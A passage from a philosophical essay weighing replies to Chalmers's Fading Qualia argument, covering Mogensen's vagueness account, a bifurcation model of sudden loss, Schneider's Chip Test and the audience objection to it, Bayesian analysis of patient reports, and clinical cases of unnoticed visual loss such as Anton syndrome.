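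Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time, keeping its shape the same. At some point it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it definitely doesn't hold a bronze of anyone else.

On this account, nobody is both conscious and badly mistaken. If we draw the line so that Joe has a brain, he has Dave's experience and describes it correctly, and if we draw it so that he doesn't, he has no experience to be wrong about. We also can't pick out a step and truly say that consciousness ended there. That would be true only if we drew the line exactly at that step, and other places to draw it are just as acceptable.

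Joe will still say that he is definitely conscious, and he will be wrong. Mogensen doesn't think this matters. Anyone who denies that Robot is conscious already accepts that Robot makes the same mistake. Chalmers's claim about introspection generalises from familiar conscious beings, and there are no agreed cases of borderline consciousness that it could include.

### The cost of borderline consciousness

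*Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) defends the possibility Mogensen needs, in which experience is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. This is different from having a dim experience, because someone who is half asleep and hears a faint hum is definitely having an experience.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, have the intuition that there can be no borderline cases of consciousness. They think that however faint an experience is, either there is something it is like to have it or there isn't. Mogensen answers that there are few explicit arguments for this view, and that those arguments face serious challenges. He adds that humans evolved from single cells through a long series of small changes, and it is hard to believe that one of them took a lineage from no consciousness to consciousness. Those who reject borderline cases therefore seem to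 have to say that everything is conscious or that nothing is. And on almost any mainstream theory, the physical basis of consciousness has vague boundaries, so insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to assuming that biological theories are false.

These are good points, but the reply relies heavily on the comparison with water. If an experience is just a pattern of brain activity, then whenever it is indeterminate whether the pattern is brain activity, it is also indeterminate whether someone has the experience. Chalmers, however, thinks that physical systems give rise to consciousness under laws of nature. It is hard to see how such a law could partly apply to Joe merely because nobody has settled what counts as a brain. Someone who agrees with Chalmers about this but thinks that the laws require neurons would need a different reply.

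Degrees of truth are also different from amounts of experience. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen points out that this doesn't answer Chalmers, because it doesn't settle what happens at the end of the series. If the quantity keeps shrinking and the quality never changes, Robot is conscious, but if the last step removes the experience altogether, the experience disappears suddenly.

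### The sentence in ever fainter pencil

Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On their view, there is an exact number of neurons at which a brain stops being a brain. If experience is brain activity, then replacing one particular neuron will end Dave's vivid experience all at once. Supervaluationists have a milder version of this problem. They have to accept that the experience ends at some step, because every way of drawing the line puts it at one, but they can't truly say which step it is.

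Mogensen argues that even a sudden loss of consciousness needn't be mysterious. Someone could write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again in pencil, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but the last copy that still counts as a sentence describes socks just as bright as the first copy does. After that, there is no description at all.

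Philosophers distinguish between a sentence's content, which is what it represents, and its vehicle, which is the marks on the page. Experiences also have content. Dave's experience, for example, represents bright uniforms and a loud crowd. Mogensen suggests that replacing neurons might gradually degrade the experience itself, which is the vehicle, while its content stays the same until the experience is gone.

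This would also explain why Joe doesn't notice. If you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you mostly end up attending to the blue of the sky. Mogensen concludes that we normally learn what our experiences are like through what they represent, and that doing so any other way is at least rare or difficult. If Joe's experience still represents bright red uniforms, he is right to say that they look bright red. He misses only that the vehicle has degraded, which few people would expect him to notice.

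Chalmers had three objections to the idea that consciousness would disappear suddenly. The first was that any particular point for the loss would be arbitrary. An epistemicist, who already believes there is a sharp boundary where the brain stops being a brain, can answer that the loss happens there. The second was that a surgeon could make experience blink on and off. Mogensen replies that ordinary experience may already blink. Some researchers think it consists of separate frames with gaps between them, which we wouldn't notice because nobody would be there to notice them. The third was that sudden loss would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know. Someone who thinks experience simply is brain activity can answer that it wouldn't, just as no law of nature jumps when the last faint sentence gives way to blank paper.

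The pencil analogy is limited because pressing more lightly makes a sentence harder to read, whereas the surgeon doesn't weaken any of the brain's signals. The operation might be more like replacing the pencil with ink, one letter at a time, which would leave the sentence intact even after all of its material had changed. Only someone who already thinks that experience needs neurons will regard the chips as damage to what carries the experience. So the analogy shows that sudden loss makes sense if silicon is the wrong material, but it gives no evidence that it is.

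### Sudden loss without a jump in the laws

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden loss without relying on vagueness. They think philosophers too readily assume that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. Many systems spend most of their time in stable states, and a tiny change in the underlying conditions can eliminate one.

Their example uses the equation

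dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where H is the vividness of a person's experience and L tracks the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. The stable states are the values at which H stops changing and to which it returns after a small disturbance. When L is 0, H is stable at 1. As L falls, the stable value of H falls too, reaching about 0.71 when L is −0.25. If L drops any further, that stable state disappears. The only one left is H = 0, so experience dies away.

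Chalmers anticipated an appeal to non-linear systems. He replied, as he did about the collapsing bridge, that there will be intermediate cases, so experience will fade. Sebastián and Martínez have a partial answer, because their system has no stable state with H between 0.71 and 0, so the surgeon could not stop the operation at a point where H would settle at 0.3.

The equation also helps with the worry that experience could blink off and on as a single neuron is removed and put back. Once H has reached zero, putting back the last neuron won't restore H, because zero remains stable until L rises above 0. The surgeon would have to put back many neurons before experience could return.

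Mogensen's main criticism is that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this. He adds that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls, and that the equation doesn't determine whether this takes a millisecond or a month. If L has only just passed the critical value, H falls very slowly at first. All that time, the patient would be fading while insisting that nothing had changed, just like Joe.

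Experience may also fade considerably before the drop. If L starts at 2, H starts at about 1.41, so experience has lost half its vividness by the time H reaches 0.71. Mogensen doesn't think we can say that people are conscious only while H is stable, because H measures vividness, and any value above zero means that there is some experience. The example shows that a smooth law can produce an abrupt loss, but it doesn't rule out a case like Joe's.

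### Replacing the visual neurons first

Suppose the surgeon first replaces all the neurons that encode visual information and leaves the rest alone. Someone who thinks experience requires neurons would naturally say that Joe now hears the crowd and feels his headache but sees nothing. Yet Joe still raves about the uniforms. On this view, he is definitely conscious and definitely wrong about a large part of his experience, which is the result Mogensen was trying to avoid.

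Mogensen therefore needs an assumption he calls neural holism, which holds that the brain activity that encodes sound or pain is conscious only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity that combines information from many areas. So Joe can't lose his vision and keep his hearing in the way just described. If the whole pattern, chips included, still counts as brain activity, he has all of Dave's experience, including the visual part, and otherwise he has none. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether Joe is conscious.

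Mogensen explains why this doesn't imply that people who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex should also lose their hearing. Their remaining neurons form a complete pattern that contains no visual information, whereas the whole pattern in Joe's case does contain visual information, which is carried by chips.

That distinction has a strange consequence. Suppose that chips have replaced so many of Joe's visual neurons that the whole pattern no longer counts as brain activity. He then feels no headache, although every neuron involved in the headache is intact. If the surgeon switched off the visual chips, which have no experience of their own, Joe would be like someone with a damaged visual cortex. He would be conscious again, and his headache would come back. This is a lot to accept in order to avoid saying that Joe is mistaken, though it isn't a contradiction.

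Mogensen supports neural holism with a better-known view called phenomenal holism, which says that a person's whole experience at a given moment is more basic than its parts. A sound or a pain is conscious only because it belongs to that whole. This would explain why the sounds, colours and aches someone has at one time form a single experience. If the whole experience is a pattern of brain activity, and the sounds and aches are parts of that pattern, neural holism follows.

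Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, so he can't easily object, but others can. According to Victor Lamme's local recurrent processing theory, activity within limited regions at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If so, experience is built up from parts that can be conscious separately, and neural holism is probably false.

But Lamme's theory is also a problem for Chalmers. Local activity at the back of the brain need not be available to the processes that let people report their experiences, so a healthy person could misjudge their experiences or miss them altogether. Chalmers's case against Joe assumes that this doesn't happen. Block accepts a theory much like Lamme's, so he can't use Mogensen's reply, but he doesn't need it either.

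Mogensen concludes that defenders of the Fading Qualia Argument face a dilemma. If they accept holism, their opponents can use the vagueness reply. If they reject it, their reasons may undermine the claim that people judge their own experience accurately. He allows that defenders might be able to avoid both problems. Geoffrey Lee, for example, has argued against holism without relying on a local theory, though Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections.

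### An unnoticed loss is possible, but is it likely?

Chalmers offered a "plausibility argument", not a conclusive proof. It was meant to show that denying consciousness to Robot has more drawbacks than one might have expected. The denial does have drawbacks. Block has to accept that rational people could be hopelessly wrong about their own experience. Mogensen needs holism together with either borderline consciousness or a sharp cut-off. Sebastián and Martínez need an equation that nobody has independent reason to believe.

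Mogensen's account seems consistent, and that is enough to show that the preservation premise doesn't follow from the absurdity of Joe's case. But it isn't evidence that consciousness would be lost. Mogensen assumes that experience requires a biological brain and shows how someone who believes this can answer Chalmers. He doesn't show that the assumption is true, and the patient's behaviour couldn't support it, since the patient would behave the same way whether or not it were true.

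In the earlier example, someone who saw a 10 per cent chance that sudden loss is possible and a 20 per cent chance that a Joe is possible had to be at least 70 per cent confident that Robot is conscious. If they also see a 30 per cent chance that consciousness could be lost in the way Mogensen describes, that minimum falls to 40 per cent. Their confidence could reasonably be higher, because a way of losing consciousness may be possible without being what would actually happen, and they may have other reasons to think that Robot is conscious. Schwitzgebel, for example, rejects the Fading Qualia Argument but thinks it unlikely that, of all the intelligent species that probably exist in the universe, humans are among the lucky few made of the right material.

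How much anyone should change their mind therefore depends on how much they relied on Chalmers's argument. Suppose someone was 60 per cent confident that the woman with the silicon brain would be conscious, and the argument raised this to 80 per cent. If Mogensen convinces them that the argument fails completely, they should return to 60 per cent. To go any lower, they would need evidence that neurons do something for consciousness that chips can't.

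## Asking the subject as parts are replaced: Schneider's Chip Test

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes an experiment that might provide evidence about whether chips can do what neurons do for consciousness. Experimenters would replace one small part of a living person's brain with a real chip, then ask the person whether anything has gone missing from their experience. In Chalmers's story, by contrast, the set-up determines what Joe will say before anyone asks him. Schneider devised this Chip Test to help decide whether machines could be conscious, but its subject is a human whose brain is becoming artificial, so the results would bear directly on the preservation premise.

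### How the test works

The Philosophers' Magazine's *Artificial You*, a review of Schneider's book of the same name, describes a patient with a tumour in a part of the brain that seems to be responsible for consciousness. A company called iBrain has developed a microchip to do that part's job, and the patient stays awake during the replacement in order to report any change. In the version that Schneider (2016) gives in a reply to Eric Schwitzgebel, the year is 2045 and the customer simply wants to upgrade an ageing brain. As a procedure, the test goes like this:

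1. A surgeon temporarily suppresses a small region that supports some part of the patient's experience, such as a patch of her visual field.
2. A chip does the region's work, taking in the signals the region used to receive and sending signals to the rest of the brain.
3. The patient, who is awake, introspects and says whether anything has changed.
4. If nothing has changed, the surgeon moves on to the next region. If something is missing, the surgeon stops and lets the tissue resume its work while engineers try to build a better chip.

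The Chip Test replaces a small part of the brain at a time, because comparing a person before and after a complete replacement can't show whether they are still conscious. When the first chip goes in, nearly all of the patient's brain is still biological, so even someone who doubts that silicon can support consciousness will agree that the patient is conscious and could notice a loss of experience.

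Schneider thinks that a patient who lost part of her visual field would probably notice. In a talk about her book *Artificial You*, Schneider adds that neuroscientists would check for the strange deficits of consciousness that the neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote about. But the patient's word is still the main evidence, and some people with brain damage don't notice what they have lost.

### Why the material might matter

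The reason to run the test is that we don't know which materials can support experience. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* points out that if microchips can't, someone who buys a brain enhancement might be paying to diminish or end their own conscious life. They would want to find this out early in the surgery.

Schneider has since adopted a more specific view. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* (November 2025), she wrote that whether a nonbiological system can be conscious depends on the physical details of its implementation, including patterns of matter and energy that involve quantum coherence. Coherence is the property that lets quantum states interfere with one another like overlapping waves. On a view like this, two chips could carry out the same computation while only one supports consciousness. She doesn't defend the view in that essay, and the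 Chip Test doesn't depend on it.

### What Schneider thinks a result would show

Schneider says it is probably a mistake to assume that brain chips will be functional isomorphs. She is interested in technology that people might really build. Such chips could be faster and more efficient than the tissue they replace, or they could only roughly reproduce the function of a minicolumn (a narrow column of neurons in the cortex).

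In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) draws on the philosopher Rosa Cao to give further reasons to expect inexact copies. The timing of a neuron's signals depends on the lengths of its branches, and small differences in timing can have large consequences. Its membrane holds tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell. Many changes also build up in the cell before they affect its firing. Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another biological neuron could reproduce all this exactly, in which case any chip in a real Chip Test would be an inexact copy.

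A single failure proves little, because a patient who loses part of her vision may have a badly designed chip, and a better one might restore it. Schneider imagines a customer who keeps going back to the company for ten years, until the designers give up because every chip they have tried leaves a deficit. The chips could be made of silicon, carbon nanotubes or some other material. Schneider would regard ten years of failure as strong evidence that machines built on those substrates aren't conscious.

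Schneider concludes only that the material of a chip that passes can support consciousness in the right surroundings. A machine full of such chips might lack anything like the working memory, attention and brainstem that matter for consciousness in humans. This caveat hardly affects the woman whose neurons have all been replaced with chips, because she keeps the organisation of a human brain. Schneider also requires the test to use the same kind of chip, with the same design, as the system in question, so a successful implant wouldn't show that an upload emulated on an ordinary computer was conscious.

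### Chips that hide a loss

Schwitzgebel suggested in a 2016 blog post, *How to Accidentally Become a Zombie Robot*, that a customer could come away from such a company wrongly convinced that its product supported consciousness. In her reply, Schneider calls a device that would cause this mistake a "sham qualia chip". She agrees that it would be horrible, but thinks we can set the possibility aside. Systematically fooling someone about their visual experience would take a great deal of extra engineering, so researchers would try to make a genuine replacement first. If they resorted to a sham, they would know it, and we could infer that a genuine replacement had proved too difficult.

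Schwitzgebel answered that he wasn't sure a sham chip would be any harder to make than a genuine one. The 2022 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* explains why. Engineers who want to replace a neuron will try to match its inputs and outputs. If silicon can't support experience, an honest engineer who matches them perfectly will make a chip that hides the loss of experience, because the rest of the brain will receive the same signals as before.

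Schneider's reply works against deliberate fraud, but a chip could mislead us without anyone intending it. The engineers have a specification for the neuron's signals but not for the experience. They can compare the chip's output with the neuron's and ask the patient how she feels, but a chip that reproduced the signals would pass both checks even if she had lost some of her experience.

### The audience problem

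David Billy Udell and Schwitzgebel developed this into a general objection in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2021). They argue that the Chip Test has an audience problem, because people who doubt that silicon can support consciousness also have reason to doubt the patient's report.

Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* makes a similar complaint about another of Schneider's tests. The AI Consciousness Test, which Schneider developed with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, keeps an AI from learning what humans say about consciousness and then examines whether it can make sense of ideas such as reincarnation and body swapping. People who think consciousness requires a biological brain will attribute a fluent answer to clever machinery, while those who readily attribute consciousness to sophisticated machines don't need the test. It would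 persuade only people who at first doubt that the machine is conscious but would change their minds after hearing it talk about ghosts and souls.

For the Chip Test, Udell and Schwitzgebel call the patient before surgery r0, the system after all n replacements rn, and any patient in between ri. If the chips are good, rn will insist that it is conscious. The intended audience doesn't believe rn, or they wouldn't need a test. Yet the test relies on their believing ri, so they need a reason to think the intermediate patients are more reliable than rn.

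Such a reason is hard to find near the end of the series, where ri is almost entirely artificial. Schneider could reply that she doesn't need those patients because her test, unlike Chalmers's argument, doesn't have to follow consciousness all the way to rn. One chip in an otherwise biological brain might be enough to find out whether the chip's material can support consciousness, and r1 is nearly the same as r0. This reply avoids the cases where the objection is most obvious, but r1's judgement about the replaced region still depends on signals from the chip. Whether the audience can trust that judgement depends on what introspection is.

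### Two views of introspection

Infallibilists hold that genuine introspection can't be wrong. On one such view, a properly formed introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, so the judgement "I'm feeling *this*", made about a pain, couldn't exist without the pain. An infallibilist who suspects that rn feels nothing will say that rn isn't introspecting, and that its "I'm in pain" comes from some other process. But ri might be using that other process too. Both systems would say the same words, so we couldn't tell from the words whether genuine introspection produced them.

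Fallibilists think introspection gathers information about a separate mental state, so it can go wrong. A fallibilist with doubts about silicon can accept that rn introspects but suppose that it gets the wrong answer. They then have no reason to be confident that ri gets the right one. The slow pace of the operation doesn't help, and as the 2022 post points out, people sometimes find it easier to fall into an error gradually.

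A commenter on that post, Alex Popescu, suggested that some infallibilists could accept the intermediate reports. These infallibilists think that beliefs about experience consist partly of the experience itself. They already accept that ri is conscious, so they should accept that ri can genuinely introspect. This is plausible for the experiences that ri still has, but the test is meant to detect a missing one. Someone could be infallible about every experience she had and still fail to notice a missing one, because an absent experience can't be part of a judgement. For example, she might keep saying "I'm thirsty" through a process that no longer included any feeling of thirst.

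### The thirst example

Schwitzgebel illustrates the problem with a simplified model of the brain. Suppose introspection takes place in a single module, which sends queries to other regions and bases its judgements on the signals that come back. Region B normally produces the feeling of thirst. A surgeon replaces all the neurons in region B with silicon chips that respond exactly as those neurons would have, and leaves the introspection module unchanged.

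The patient now wonders whether she is still thirsty. Her introspection module queries region B as usual, and the chips return the signal the neurons would have returned. The module can't distinguish this signal from the old one, so she concludes that she is as thirsty as before and tells the surgeon that nothing has faded. She is right only if the chips produce thirst, but she would be just as careful and confident if they didn't.

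If the surgeon instead replaces the introspection module, the patient may feel thirst as before, but it is uncertain whether she still introspects. If introspection is a conscious process, a module made of the wrong material would only imitate it.

As Schwitzgebel says, real introspection is unlikely to work this neatly. But the argument assumes only that a patient's report about an experience depends on signals from the parts of the brain that support the experience. A defender of the Chip Test could deny this by supposing that experience affects the patient's judgement in some way other than through these signals. But then a chip that matched the neurons' signals wouldn't match everything the neurons do, and the example would no longer be about an exact replacement.

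### The same objection to the Fading Qualia Argument

Schwitzgebel applied the objection to Chalmers in 2022, and the 2024 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* makes it more precise. The paper picks out two systems in the middle of the series, Entity I and Entity J, with J slightly closer to the all-silicon Robot. If Robot isn't conscious, the audience can reasonably assume that J isn't either, but can't assume the same about I.

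Someone who distrusts Robot's claims to see red should therefore distrust J's claims too. But J differs only slightly from the being I, and Chalmers needs the audience to trust I when it says its experience is vivid at the point where it might be fading. Chalmers can't justify that trust by citing how well ordinary humans introspect, because the audience wants to know whether I still resembles them in this respect. Even a proof that introspection is infallible wouldn't be enough, since the audience could still ask whether I was introspecting.

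Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant if Chalmers, Robot and everyone in between were conscious and described their experience correctly. Some readers will take that elegance as a modest reason to believe it, but it will do little to persuade people whose original worry was that nature might not be so elegant.

The two proposals fail to persuade this audience for the same reason, but we could learn different things by trying them. Because Chalmers's chips are exact, we can predict all of Joe's answers. Schneider's test has some value as evidence because its chips are inexact, so the patient might complain.

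### Putting numbers on the patient's report

Bayes's rule can show how much a report should change someone's mind. Let H be the hypothesis that the chip preserves the experience its region used to support, and let R be the patient's report that nothing has changed. Then

P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / [P(R | H) × P(H) + P(R | not H) × P(not H)]

The table gives three cases, each starting from a confidence of 0.5 in H. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has run the experiment.

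| Case | Chance of "nothing has changed" if H is true | Chance of "nothing has changed" if H is false | Confidence in H after that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chip | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inexact chip, hopeful observer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inexact chip, sceptical observer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The exact chip is the case of the woman with the silicon brain again, and the report is no evidence either way.

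With an inexact chip, the hopeful observer thinks that a patient who had lost an experience would be less likely to say that all was well. The calculation is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. This observer must believe that whatever destroys the experience also tends to disturb the signals behind the report. This could happen if, for example, a chemical process in neurons both supports experience and affects when they fire. Replacing those neurons with a chip that lacks the process might then end the experience and noticeably change the signals.

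The sceptical observer thinks that one patient in ten will complain because of some fault in the chip, but that an experience could disappear without making a complaint any more likely. The patient's report therefore doesn't change this observer's confidence, and the observer has applied Bayes's rule correctly. The two observers disagree about how experience is related to what people say, and the patient's report can't settle that disagreement.

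### Why repeated reports add little

A company with ten successful operations might claim that its evidence was overwhelming. For the hopeful observer, each favourable report multiplies the odds on H by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Ten independent reports would raise the odds from even to about 58 to 1, or 98 per cent confidence.

But the reports aren't independent, because all ten patients judge their experience through the same kind of chip. If its signals can keep one patient from noticing a loss, they can probably do the same to the others. Asking the same patient ten times, or replacing ten of her brain regions, has the same problem.

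Suppose the observer's figure of 0.6 is an average over two possibilities that seem equally likely if the chips don't preserve experience. Either patients can usually tell, and report no change only 30 per cent of the time, or the chips hide the loss, and patients report no change 90 per cent of the time. The first report of no change still raises confidence in H to 0.6, but the second raises it only to 0.64, and ten raise it to about 0.67. More reports can't raise it any higher, because patients whose chips preserve experience and patients whose chips hide its loss report no change equally often.

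More operations would still help find faulty chips and show that the engineers could copy tissue reliably. To get past 0.67, the observer would need a different kind of evidence, one that could distinguish a chip that preserves experience from a chip that only sends the right signals.

### Which doubters the test could persuade

The test could persuade someone who thinks experience probably affects how the brain works but isn't sure whether chips can produce it. They would expect a chip without experience to fail at some of the replaced region's tasks. If patients saw, spoke and introspected just as before, the accuracy of the copy would itself be evidence that the chip produces experience, so the case wouldn't rest entirely on what patients say about their feelings. The test could also reassure someone who already thinks the right organisation is enough for experience but worries that engineers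 will get it wrong.

The chip test couldn't persuade someone who thinks that consciousness depends on the material in a way that doesn't affect the brain's signals. Schneider's recent view about quantum coherence may or may not be of this kind. If coherence affected the firing of neurons, chips without it might produce detectable changes in behaviour. If it didn't, patients would say the same things with or without it, so on her own view their reports wouldn't show whether the chips were conscious.

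Schneider's 2025 essay doesn't mention the Chip Test or reply to the audience problem. It recommends a toolkit of tests, including Spectral Phi, a new measure she developed with Mark Bailey, and measures from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another. Such measures don't depend on anyone's report, so they avoid the difficulty about introspection. But a doubter would first have to accept that they track consciousness, and that requires a theory.

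The essay also offers what Schneider calls an error theory of chatbots' claims to be conscious. Like Babic and Wilson's argument, it attributes those claims to training on human writing. A sceptic can similarly attribute the patient's report that she is thirsty to the chip's signals. This explanation casts less doubt on her report, because she learned the word "thirsty" by being thirsty, but that history doesn't show whether the chip that has just replaced part of her brain supports consciousness.

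According to PRISM's *Organoids, LLMs, and tests for AI consciousness, with Prof Susan Schneider*, Schneider would also like to connect brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown in a laboratory, to a language model that could report their experience. A sceptic would have even more reason to doubt these reports than those in the Chip Test, because the language model would have learned to talk about feelings from human text.

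### When the patient reports a loss

A patient's report that part of her vision has gone may provide more evidence than a report that nothing has changed. The hopeful observer puts the chance of a reported loss at 0.1 if the chip preserves experience and 0.4 if it doesn't. One such report lowers this observer's confidence in H from 0.5 to 0.2, whereas a favourable report raised it only to 0.6. The sceptical observer puts both chances at 0.1, so a reported loss doesn't change that observer's confidence either.

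Another reason to take a complaint seriously is that people on both sides can usually believe it. A functionalist will expect the patient's experience to change if the chip sends the wrong signals, and someone who thinks neurons are essential already expected a loss. The complaint also comes from a brain that is still mostly biological, and a chip designed to imitate healthy tissue wouldn't normally lead her to make it.

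Even so, the patient could be wrong, because a chip might produce thirst but fail to send the signal that lets her recognise it. A reader of Schneider's 2016 reply suggested, and Schwitzgebel agreed, that the chip might also support an experience that isn't part of the patient's own consciousness. She would then report a loss even though the chip was conscious. Her complaint is therefore good evidence that she has lost something, but weaker evidence that the chip's material can't support any experience.

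A patient's report of loss is even weaker evidence while the technology is crude. Suppose that patients with early chips report a loss 80 per cent of the time if silicon can support experience and 90 per cent of the time if it can't. One such report would then lower confidence that silicon can support experience only from 0.5 to about 0.47. This supports Schneider's decision to wait for years of failures, provided that the engineers try different designs, because repeated failures of chips with the same flaw, like repeated successes, would not be independent evidence.

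Her conclusion from those years is harder to accept. A chip that had exactly the same effects on the rest of the brain as the tissue it replaced could never cause a complaint, because the rest of the brain would behave as it did before. Every complaint therefore means that the chip's effects differ from the tissue's. Ten years of complaints would be good evidence that engineers couldn't make chips that did the job of neurons, which is what Cao's account of neurons would lead us to expect. We still wouldn't know whether a chip that did the whole job would support experience.

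A failure would be most informative if patients reported a loss even though the chips matched the neurons on every signal engineers could measure. The reports would then have to come from an unmeasured physical difference. Researchers could look for a property of neurons that affects what people say about their experience, and test whether a chip with that property ended the complaints.

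## What patients and existing neural implants show

Chalmers's argument and Schneider's Chip Test both rely on people noticing when part of their experience disappears. Nobody has tested this by replacing a person's visual neurons with chips, but strokes and eye diseases destroy parts of people's vision, and many of these patients say that nothing is wrong.

### Blind patients who say they can see

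Anton syndrome is a rare condition in which someone is blind and doesn't know it. The usual cause is damage to both occipital lobes, which contain the first areas of cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The eyes still work, and the pupils still shrink in bright light.

*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who had a haemorrhage towards the back of the right side of his brain. The left side was already damaged. He couldn't identify objects by sight but recognised them by touch, and he didn't blink when something moved suddenly towards his eyes. On his fifth day in hospital, after surgery, he could give his name, the month and the hospital he was in, and he said he could see. When doctors showed him a pair of scissors, he reported seeing a white coat. On another occasion he misidentified a watch and, when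 corrected, insisted he had named it correctly. About a month after admission, when he could recognise objects close to his face, he acknowledged that his vision was poor.

*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman with strokes affecting both occipital lobes who behaved in much the same way. She walked into objects but maintained that she could see. When someone asked about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly and wrongly. At meals she felt for her cutlery, and she accepted help while denying that anything was wrong with her sight.

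Neither case is clean evidence about a rational person. The woman had mild dementia, and Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out delirium or the after-effects of a seizure in the man.

It is also uncertain whether such patients have lost all visual experience. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues) describes a man who called a comb in front of him a small exercise book. When asked whether the image might come from his memory, he replied that he did see an exercise book. He may have mistaken a vivid mental image for sight. If so, he was having a visual experience, as he believed, and was wrong only about its source.

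This can't explain every case. Many patients with Anton syndrome don't describe objects that aren't there. One man who couldn't say how many fingers his doctor was holding up shouted that he could see well. And some blind people have elaborate hallucinations, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome, but know that they are blind.

### Losses that clear-headed people miss

More common conditions provide better evidence. Anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own deficit, often accompanies hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field. In the studies that Michel and colleagues collected, 19 to 88 per cent of hemianopia patients were unaware of their loss. Some of this spread may come from when patients were tested. The study that found 19 per cent tested them within a week of a stroke, and another that found 62 per cent tested them within 24 hours. The second study excluded people with dementia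 or schizophrenia, so those conditions can't explain its result.

*Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a systematic review, cites a larger group of 479 patients, of whom 16 per cent didn't complain of losing part of their visual field. This is weaker evidence than if they hadn't noticed the loss, since a patient may notice it but have other things to worry about after a stroke.

Eye disease can have the same effect without damaging the brain. Age-related macular degeneration destroys the centre of the retina. In a study of 153 people with the condition, 56 per cent were unaware of the resulting gaps in their vision. Some of the gaps were about as large as a hand held at arm's length.

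Another of the patients Michel and colleagues discuss had lost all his colour vision. He said that coloured objects looked greyish, but he was astonished when doctors confronted him with the deficit, and he blamed the lighting. When asked whether he had found it difficult to eat colourless food, he said no, because you just know what colour food is, and spinach is green. He described his present experience correctly but hadn't noticed that it had changed. In the Chip Test, patients are asked whether anything has changed, so the test could miss a loss like his. It would be better to ask them what things look like now and compare their answers with those they gave before the operation.

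People can also be unaware that one side of their body is paralysed. According to *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, this affects about 32 per cent of patients very soon after damage to the right hemisphere, 18 per cent within the first week and 5 per cent at six months. *The neurological implications of metacognition* puts the rate at 10 to 18 per cent among acute stroke patients with weakness on one side. These patients are mistaken about what their bodies can do rather than about an experience, so they tell us less about Joe than the patients with visual loss do.

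### Why people don't notice

Michel and colleagues propose that people discover a visual deficit in roughly three steps. The brain predicts what normal vision would deliver, it compares this prediction with the incoming signals, and a mismatch produces an error signal that leads the person to revise their beliefs about their sight. On this "no news is good news" account, a person who gets no error signal goes on believing that their vision is fine.

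The process can fail at any step. An internally generated image can stand in for the missing input. A lesion that destroys vision may also destroy the tissue needed to imagine normal vision, which leaves nothing to compare the input with. Glaucoma develops over 10 to 15 years, so a patient's expectations may adjust as fast as their sight deteriorates. Or the parts of the brain that revise beliefs may be damaged.

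This account predicts, oddly, that a complete loss can be harder to notice than a partial one, because someone who still has some vision is better able to form an expectation of what they should see, and so to notice when it isn't met. Indeed, several patients realised they had been blind only when their sight began to return.

### Chalmers's reply and the healthy eye patient

Chalmers replies that patients who deny their blindness aren't fully rational, whereas Joe is. He writes that once someone's means of forming beliefs are damaged, "anything goes", and the person might as easily believe they are Napoleon.

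Anton syndrome provides some support for this. Most people with cortical blindness don't deny it, as *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* points out, so damage to both occipital lobes can't be enough to produce the denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a 57-year-old man who had strokes in both occipital lobes twice, five years apart. After the first, he could perceive only light but didn't deny his loss of sight, and he developed Anton syndrome after the second. Perhaps the second stroke damaged something he needed to recognise his blindness. But he could still perceive light after the first, so his case also fits the prediction that people notice partial losses more easily.

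Chalmers's reply works much less well for more common conditions. Someone with macular degeneration has a damaged retina and may reason as well as anyone else. People with hemianopia often accept that they have lost part of their sight as soon as a doctor demonstrates it, whereas people with delusions usually keep their beliefs when shown evidence against them. So some rational people do overlook a large loss.

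A weaker version of the reply still holds. All these patients have lost signals as well as experience. They bump into things, miss objects on one side or can't tell red from green, whereas Joe can do everything that Dave can. In *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, Macpherson (2010) considers Anton patients together with philosophical zombies, beings that behave like conscious people but have no experience. Both would sincerely claim to see, but a zombie would have recognised the scissors. No known patient has lost an experience and kept every ability that went with it.

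This is a problem for Chalmers because people seem to rely on the signals to notice a loss. If Michel and colleagues are right, a patient discovers a deficit when the input doesn't match the brain's expectations, or when they fail a test they expected to pass. Joe's chips send exactly the signals his brain expects, and he passes every test, so he would have no way of finding out if his experience faded. The clinical evidence makes it less surprising that nobody would notice if experience faded while the signals stayed the same, though it doesn't show that this could happen.

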